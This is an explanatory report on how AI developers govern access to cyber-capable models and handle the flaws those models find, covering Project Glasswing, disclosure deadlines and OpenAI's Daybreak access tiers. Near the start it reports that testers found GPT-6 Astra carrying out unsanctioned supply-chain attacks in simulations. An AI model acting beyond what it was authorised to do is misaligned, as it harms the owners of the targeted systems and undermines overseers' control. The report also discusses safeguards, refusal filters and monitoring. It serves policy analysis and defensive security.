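# Vulnerability disclosure and partner access for AI models that can find and exploit software flaws

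## Why these models force decisions about access and disclosure

Vulnerability disclosure means telling the people who maintain a piece of software about a security flaw in it, and later telling the public. Human researchers developed its customs over several decades, around the pace at which people find flaws. During 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI became able to find serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and network software, and to write working attacks on them. The two companies must now decide who may use these models and what should happen to the flaws the models find.

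Decisions about access and disclosure concern the flaws that models find in ordinary software. If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finds a flaw in a database, for example, that flaw is a problem for whoever maintains the database and for everyone who runs it. Models also have faults of their own. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software it depends on) in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI has to correct that fault by changing the model or the controls around it.

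### One flaw from start to finish

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should not allow. For example, a program might receive a name over a network and copy it into a buffer, which is a stretch of memory, with room for 100 characters. The programmer assumed that no name would be longer, so the program doesn't check the length. If 300 characters arrive, the program keeps copying past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Programmers call this kind of flaw a memory-safety bug. Often the program just crashes, but sometimes an attacker can use the overwriting to take control of it.

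An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw to carry out an attack, and writing one generally takes much more skill than noticing the missing check. A patch is the repair, in this case a line of code that rejects the name if it is too long. Until a patch exists, the flaw is called a zero-day. Usually there is no patch because the software's maker does not know about the flaw.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system. Anyone could crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a couple of pieces of data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked up the 25 March patch in the public code and found that the developers had added one short check among lines that were mostly 25 to 27 years old.

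A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap, and it is dangerous because the patch is public. Anyone can compare the old and new versions, and the changed lines tend to reveal the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw in this state an n-day, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported finding a server running a program that made these comparisons around the clock. The program worked out what each fix to popular website software had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it against sites still running the old version, without needing a person's approval for the steps.

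Some flaws are logic bugs, in which software applies the wrong rule, rather than memory errors such as buffer overruns. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, describes one that the model found in a mobile phone. It let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them as well. Logic bugs have been harder for AI tools to detect, but that may change. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reported on 4 December that Anthropic had tested four approaches to finding them, with results in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler.

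### The people involved

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* separates the finder, who identifies a vulnerability, from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though one person often does both. The vendor created or maintains the product. For open-source software, the vendor is usually a maintainer, who is often unpaid. Deployers run the software and have to install the patch. A coordinator helps the others work together, which matters most when one flaw affects many products.

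Most of these people were involved when a flaw was found in Java, the programming language. Volz and Freedman reported in November 2026, in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, that a start-up named Calif had found the flaw with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model. It could let a hacker reach sensitive internal systems from outside. Calif was both finder and reporter. Oracle, which owns the Java trademark and sells commercial licences, released a patch on 17 November. Before the release, Calif spent several days working with government agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain) and with companies such as Google and Microsoft. The banks, hospitals and airlines that use Java were deployers, and they remained exposed until they installed the patch.

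A downstream vendor, a company that builds someone else's code into its own product, often stands between the original maintainer and the user. Researchers at the security company Forescout encountered this when they used AI models to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over networks. They confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026). Siemens found that some of its building automation controllers contained affected code, while other vendors were still investigating. A fix to the stack doesn't protect a controller until Siemens issues an update and the owner installs it. Some of the affected products no longer had a vendor to issue an update.

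The timing of every step in this arrangement depends on whether attackers already know of the flaw, which the finder can rarely tell. Secrecy protects users while the maintainer works on a fix, as long as no attacker knows of the flaw. Once one does, secrecy hides the flaw only from users.

### Private reports and the deadline

That uncertainty lay behind a long dispute among security researchers. Some reported flaws privately to the vendor and published the details once a fix was out, which supporters called "responsible disclosure". Others favoured "full disclosure", publishing the details to everyone at once. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) sets out both cases. Private reporting gives the vendor a chance to patch before attackers learn of the flaw. Full disclosure lets users protect themselves immediately against attacks that may already be under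 way, and it pressures the vendor to hurry.

Evans and colleagues, all members of Google's security team, saw no consensus on which policy left users safer. But they did see some vendors abuse "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years. In the meantime, hostile parties often found the same flaws with the same methods. A researcher who had promised silence had no remedy, since publishing would look irresponsible.

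They proposed keeping the private report but adding a deadline. For a critical flaw in widely deployed software, they suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper bound. If the vendor missed the deadline or refused to act, the researcher would publish an analysis and any workarounds. They later explained that the deadline was meant to help users, not as a punishment. After two months, they thought, users were better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it, even without a patch. Google lengthened the period to 90 days in 2015, and 90 days is still the usual starting point. The procedure is now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a more neutral name. The finder tells the maintainer privately and allows time for a fix before the flaw becomes public.

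Vendors got faster at fixing flaws. Tim Willis, of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, recalled that some fixes took more than six months around 2014; by 2019, vendors fixed 97.7% of the team's reports within its 90-day limit. These are the team's own figures, and they don't include a comparison group of vendors without a deadline, so they can't show how much of the improvement the deadline caused. Willis also conceded that aiming for faster patches might be making hasty ones more common, with vendors "papering over the cracks". He argued for urgency because the team regularly found that attackers had already discovered and exploited flaws it had just reported, which he called bug collisions.

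All of this assumed that vendors could keep up with the reports. In 2020, Willis warned that slow patching would leave the industry with more flaws than it could fix. He was worried about programmers introducing bugs too fast, but six years later it was the discovery of bugs that had sped up.

### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, offering it only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding it. They were more worried by its ability to combine several flaws into one complete attack than by its ability to find complex flaws.

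Mythos Preview was far better than Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had since patched them. Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it counted 181 working exploits and 29 more cases in which the model got part of the way. Willison, who quoted these figures on launch day, thought Anthropic's caution about releasing the model was justified, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a good way to build buzz.

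Outside tests gave similar results. AISI ran Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated network built for practice attacks. A full takeover of the network takes 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to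 them, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones.

Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed a full corporate attack simulation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI believed that such skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which would mean that a developer can produce it without intending to.

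The newest comparable result dates from 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

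It is debatable how far this result applies to real networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders responded, and a misconfigured router exposed internal services that the models should have had to work to reach. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems fair as a description of the models' skill, since larger budgets or human guidance could improve the scores, but less so of the danger to a real company, because the lack of defenders and the faulty router both made the attack easier.

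Merely testing one of these models on real software can uncover flaws that no maintainer knows about, which the tester then has to report. Flaws in a cyber range don't need reporting, because the range is simulated. Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware. The model solved 86, though none in the most difficult category, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited new zero-days in a widely deployed database system and a common browser, and Irregular had to start disclosing them.

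Deliberate searches find far more flaws. OpenAI announced on 4 November, in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, that a single run of its automated system had validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and generated patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account gain more control over the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had already found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but checking, reporting and patching them.

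### Two separate decisions

A developer must decide who may use such a model and which of their requests it will refuse. Anthropic argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It expected that if someone released a similar model without such safeguards, almost anyone could soon exploit flawed software cheaply. The developer must also decide whether to report a flaw the model finds, whom to tell, and when the details should become public.

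Deciding who can use a model is separate from deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds. A developer could confine a model to its own staff, collect thousands of zero-days and report none of them. Outsiders could not misuse the model, but the flaws would stay in the software for others to find. Or a developer could sell the model to anyone and report everything its own scans found. Maintainers would receive those reports, but attackers could use the same model to search for flaws. With Glasswing, Anthropic chose to restrict the model and disclose the findings.

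People with access to widely available models may also disclose the flaws they find. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. He found the flaw in six hours and reported it. Forescout's researchers also used generally available models, at an estimated cost of $1,200 to $2,300, and reported 54 of the new flaws they found to developers and maintainers. But the operator of the server that Google discovered used several language models, some of them running on the operator's own computers, to break into websites.

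A developer's promise to disclose covers only the flaws the developer finds. Unless the terms of access set rules for reporting, each outside user who finds a flaw decides whether to report it, and a developer that admits more users has more of those decisions to worry about.

Restricting access to a model also becomes less effective over time. Haigh, citing AISI, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to six months behind the leading models, and expected them to reach Astra's level in cyberattacks during 2027. On that estimate, holding back a model gives defenders months to report and patch flaws before anyone can use a similarly capable open-weight model to find them.

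## Choosing the first partners and their terms

A developer that withholds a model from the public but wants defenders to use it must decide which organisations to admit, what security to require of them, what work to permit, who pays, and what the partners must report. Anthropic faced these choices with Mythos Preview and responded with Project Glasswing.

### From 50 organisations to about 200

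When it launched the programme on 7 April 2026, Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

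On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. They covered industries mostly missing from the original group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reported that BT was the first British company to join. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times story cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that ENISA was apparently still negotiating its terms.

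A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with blocks on cybersecurity work that an attacker could also use. Fortune (2026) reported that partners who already had Mythos Preview received the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic was still admitting new partners in August.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use weaker Claude models with fewer refusals. The merged programme has three access tiers, and Glasswing members moved into the least restricted, Specialized Access. They didn't need new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). On 1 December, Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page still gave the membership as of April.

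### Whom to select

An organisation can fix a flaw fastest when it owns the code. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, it doesn't have to persuade another company that the flaw is real, and it can release one update that protects everyone who installs it. This was a large part of Anthropic's reasoning when it chose its first partners. They maintained software that many other organisations rely on, so Anthropic argued that fixing their code would reduce the risk for billions of people.

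Some evidence suggests that organizations patch flaws faster when they own the code. In May, companies using Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code with a publicly available model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects were much slower to patch the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic said this was largely because the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

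Infrastructure operators, such as banks and power companies, are a less obvious choice because they run a lot of software they can't change. When they find a flaw in it, they have to report it and wait for a fix. But they can repair the software they wrote themselves, and they can test how an attacker might move through their particular mix of systems. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and most of the utilities joined in June.

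Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks protect many customers, who may benefit from the firms' access without having their own. The firms also gain an advantage over competitors that Anthropic did not select. Open-source bodies such as the Linux Foundation look after code that almost everyone uses and few people pay for. Anthropic directed individual maintainers to apply separately through its Claude for Open Source programme.

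Anthropic has published its selection criteria only in outline. In April it described the partners as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. In June it added that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It didn't explain how it made the estimate. Since the figure applied only to "most" partners, it can't have been a requirement for selection.

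Anthropic admitted about 200 organisations, but many more must have fitted these descriptions. It has said that it consulted existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but it has not otherwise explained how it chose. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying tends to favour organisations that can afford it, though nobody has shown that it changed who got in.

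The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a fuller account of why Anthropic might turn an applicant down. Anthropic considers the applicant's main business, the laws under which it operates, whether its identity can be confirmed, and whether someone could divert the model to another use or compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. If NATO did get access in June, military ties did not automatically rule out an applicant then. Anthropic attached no weights or cut-offs to these factors, so applicants can't use them to work out their chances.

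### Security requirements and permitted work

Someone could steal access to the model from any partner. Programs typically connect to a model with an API key, which works like a password, so a thief who copied a partner's key could do much of what the partner could do. The partner's files are also worth stealing because they describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

Anthropic required the organisations it added in June to meet its security requirements before they got access, but it did not publish those requirements. The closest public equivalent is the list of controls for new Specialized Access applicants in the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An applicant must use phishing-resistant logins, use only company accounts and managed devices, limit outgoing network traffic, run background checks on staff and restrict its use of API keys. The applicant can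 give access to no more than 25 people. The list is a poor guide to what Anthropic asked of the first 50 partners, though, because Glasswing members keep their old terms for the models they were already using.

Anthropic expected partners to concentrate on finding vulnerabilities in their own code, testing finished programs without seeing the source code, securing the laptops and servers on their networks, and running penetration tests, which are practice attacks that the system's owner has authorised. The 40 or so additional organisations could scan open-source software as well as their own.

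By June many partners were also using the model to write patches and check new code before release. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls.

Anthropic limited partners to cybersecurity work and used automated classifiers to monitor for misuse, but not to block anything, because partners' legitimate requests may look exactly like an attacker's. A partner often has to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers would also block that work. Without blocking, however, Anthropic would learn of any misuse only after the model had answered, so the safety of the arrangement depended heavily on choosing the right partners.

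### Who pays

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for partners to run Mythos Preview. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. (A token is a fragment of text, usually a few characters long.) At those prices, a scan in which the model read 100 million tokens of code and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750.

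The credits also had to cover organisations that joined later, and Anthropic did not announce how it would divide them. An even split among 200 organisations would give each $500,000. That would pay for many small scans, but OpenAI spent more than twice as much on its single run over the Linux kernel.

Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to help open-source maintainers cope. The Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. At Anthropic's list prices, the credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the cash.

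That balance looks questionable because, by Anthropic's account, the bottleneck by late May was checking and patching flaws. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing them. In June Anthropic promised to shift its support steadily from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them. Its next large contribution, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), was a $35 million fund, again in credits, for groups that help to secure open-source projects.

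### What partners must report back

Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, including the fixed vulnerabilities that it could disclose. It asked much less of its partners, who would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Neither the April nor the June announcement required partners to tell Anthropic about each flaw they find, or to publish a flaw once it has a fix. Anthropic's private contracts may contain such rules. In May, Anthropic changed its confidentiality terms to let partners share findings outside the programme, according to Creative Collaboration's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* (2026).

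A partner that fixes its own product has little need for a reporting rule, because the vendor already knows about the flaw. But when a partner finds a flaw in someone else's software and no rule applies, the public has to trust the partner to report it.

### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May. It gave totals and a few examples rather than details, saying that describing flaws before users had installed the patches would put those users at risk. It reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. After one month, most partners had each found hundreds of these in their own software, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

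Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up traffic to websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers, but Anthropic didn't publish a rate for either. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

The partners counted flaws in their own code, and Anthropic added up what they reported. Its May update credited the 10,000 flaws to Anthropic and its partners together in one place, and to the partners alone in another. Anthropic probably meant the partners alone, since it credited only them again in June. By the May update, its own scans of open-source software had turned up 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical, most of which nobody had checked. If the total included those, the partners would have found about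 4,000, which is hard to reconcile with most of the 50 partners finding hundreds each.

Outsiders could check very little of this. In April, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, searched the CVE records, which give each publicly known vulnerability an identifier and often credit its finder. It found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, but only one that anyone had explicitly tied to Glasswing. That record was for a flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited on its own in FreeBSD, another free operating system.

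VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic by November and judged the results harshly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* repeated that judgment. The figures behind it come from Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out, they leave out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. The criticism may be fair to Anthropic's scanning, but it doesn't show how well the partners did.

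Mozilla's result is easier to examine because anyone can read Firefox's code and security notices. Anthropic cited it as the experience of an outside tester. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the model helped one capable team. But Mozilla has been fixing browser flaws for decades, and a water company may benefit less from the same model.

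In October, Anthropic said that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. The partner data came from 33 reports, and the organisations had sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The reports averaged about 3,900 vulnerabilities each.

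Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it had surveyed only a limited number of partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. There were about 200 members and 33 reports, so assuming that the other members found as much as those that reported would give a multiple of roughly five or six. That assumption seems optimistic, because organisations that had used the model heavily probably had more to report and more reason to report it.

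Organisations had released just over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, or about 7% of the number of flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share of flaws with a fix could be higher.

### How OpenAI and Google chose their first users

OpenAI introduced its programme for vetting users, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, before Glasswing began, and announced an expansion on 14 April. It criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos but then also restricted its own Cyber model, according to a TechCrunch headline of 30 April cited by AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI vetted individual security researchers as well as organisations, whereas Anthropic's Glasswing announcements were about organisations. By September, OpenAI was limiting the advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to users who passed its vetting programme, Daybreak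 Blue.

Google relied more on companies that sell security to others. In early September it released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to "trusted defenders" in its Fairwind Program, together with CodeMender, its tool for patching code. Google reported more than 650 partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Datadog. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Google itself were also among Anthropic's launch partners, so a few large American firms had early access to restricted models from more than one developer.

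Neither OpenAI nor Google had published its eligibility criteria at that point, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security research from disclose.io. Anthropic had described its partners loosely, but a rejected applicant could at least argue with those descriptions.

### The objection that early access is unequal

All eleven named launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and Nolan (2026) described the group on launch day as Big Tech and cybersecurity firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. *Policy Pulse* objected in September that private vetting lists exclude independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and small organisations that handle vulnerability reports. Its objection was to OpenAI and Google, but it also applies to Glasswing as it stood in April.

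Defenders outside the programme miss the chance to scan their own code, and they may also struggle to keep up with new patches. When large vendors find flaws ten times as fast, they release many more patches, and a hospital with two IT staff has to install each one before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI, according to CyberScoop.

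Anthropic also has a commercial interest in Glasswing because, as The Decoder pointed out, it sells Claude Security as protection against the threat that Glasswing publicises. This is a reason for Anthropic to publish the selection criteria and the results, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic chose the wrong partners.

Anthropic replied that it had to begin with the defenders whose fixes would protect the most people. It accepted that the group was too small. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But it still lacked the safeguards to admit so many, and it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On that view, giving the most important vendors a few months of access was better than waiting until everyone could have it safely. Willison, who was not a partner,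 called this a reasonable trade-off.

The reply is convincing for widely used software. A small clinic that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, provided the clinic installs the update. The argument is much weaker for the clinic's booking system if a small local company wrote it. Nobody in Glasswing had a particular reason to look at that code, but an attacker with a similar model could examine it.

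Anthropic tried to reach small companies without giving them direct access to the model. In August it let business customers use Claude Security, running on Mythos 5, to scan their own code. It also began working with security companies to build the model into their products. Customers of these products receive a list of flaws or a suggested patch, and can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic considered this much safer than direct access, since the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model. A company with four programmers benefits only if it can afford the product and has time to deal with the results.

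The October merger let independent researchers and volunteer maintainers with ordinary paid subscriptions apply to use Mythos models directly for defensive work, though only in the most restricted of the three tiers. This answers much of the objection, but it came about six months after the first partners announced their access.

The early partners still have an advantage. A new applicant for Specialized Access must show it has authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers and explain what it can't do in the tier below. Running critical infrastructure is no longer enough to qualify. A water company that joined Glasswing in June moved into Specialized Access automatically, while a similar company that applied in December would probably get a lower tier.

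## Vetting users and setting access tiers

A developer can choose fifty partners one at a time, but it needs a standard process once anyone can apply for a restricted model. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had settled on similar processes. Each company checks who the applicant is and what security work they do, then assigns an access tier that determines which models they may use and which requests those models will refuse.

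Developers need access tiers because a defender's request may look just like an attacker's. Refusing everyone would keep a hospital from getting a working exploit to test its patch, but answering everyone would help thieves.

OpenAI explains to its users that a filter outside the model may block a request before the model answers, or the model may decline it because of its training. A developer can switch off the filter for one vetted user, but the model's own refusals remain until the developer trains a different version.

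### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels by May, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders could use the same model with fewer blocks on tasks such as analysing malware, though OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group that protected critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained that model mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much better at security work than GPT-5.5.

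In June OpenAI released the full version of that model and expanded Daybreak, its suite of security tools, according to its *Daybreak* (2026). On 10 August it split vetted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red users, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI had trained the new model to refuse less and also to find zero-days and combine exploits, so Red users now got greater capability as well as fewer refusals.

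GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra skill did not extend to every task. On OpenAI's own test of finding flaws and writing them up, it did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thought this was because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. That is a drawback when a maintainer has to act on the report.

### The tiers at the end of November

OpenAI often revises the list of models in each tier. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI gave these rules:

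| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Code review, threat modelling, patching | Rating flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research |
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
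| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI advises most security teams to start with Blue. But Blue doesn't reduce refusals on the GPT-6.2 models, and it reduces them on Astra only in organisations that also have Red. Other Blue users who want fewer refusals have to use another model, such as GPT-6 Sol. As recently as 21 November, OpenAI gave Blue users only the standard safeguards on Astra, though it was working on a change.

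Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the model Calif used to find the Java flaw, requires separate approval, even for organisations already in Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI acknowledges that some may have it as an exception.

### The same request at different levels

When OpenAI introduced the two tiers, it published several models' answers to a request for a tool that would get past a Mac's protection for stored passwords and read private data from a web browser. A tester might use the tool to show a company what a thief could take from an employee's laptop, but it would be just as useful to the thief. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, both with standard safeguards and with Blue, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though OpenAI reserved that model for Red users.

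OpenAI also measured how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as combining exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, which switches off the outside filter. The model's training was therefore enough to make it refuse nearly all of these requests without the filter. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

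These figures understate how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because OpenAI picked requests of the kind it reserves for Red. An earlier comparison, published by OpenAI in May, covered more ordinary work. The user asked for a demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw. By default, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program to check for vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, it wrote the attack and a dummy server to test it on.

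The user then asked to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even for a vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool to do it and tested the tool on a local copy. The published request included no proof that the user had permission to attack the site. The site's owner therefore depended for protection on OpenAI's earlier decision to trust the user and on any monitoring afterwards.

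### Checks on people, accounts and projects

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form and completes a business check with Persona, a verification firm, and then OpenAI makes its own checks. Governments apply separately. Such checks make it harder to join under a false name, or to return under a new one after losing access. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant could help strengthen security more widely. Signing a contract doesn't guarantee a company access.

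Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small sign-in device that, unlike a typed password, can't be captured by a fake login page. OpenAI turns off passwords and text-message codes for these accounts, so a user who loses every sign-in method and the recovery keys may lose the account. OpenAI first gave individual users until 1 September to adopt hardware keys, then extended the deadline to 1 October for existing users. Organisations in Red must make staff use single sign-on, a central company login that lets the organisation cut off an employee who leaves.

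For API access, OpenAI approves an organisation, whose owner then turns on Daybreak for particular projects. An API key from one project won't work for another. For example, a thief who copies the key used by a company's public chatbot can't use it to reach the security team's cyber models.

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user who signs in through ChatGPT must also turn on a switch before making the request. Leaving access off by default makes it less likely that an employee who doesn't need attack tools gets them by accident. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI normally adds a network allowlist, a list of internet addresses from which it will accept requests, so someone with a stolen key would have to send requests from inside the company's network.

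OpenAI bars approved organisations from reselling Daybreak, building it into a product or letting outsiders use it. Without this rule, a single approved company could pass the model's abilities on to thousands of people OpenAI had not vetted.

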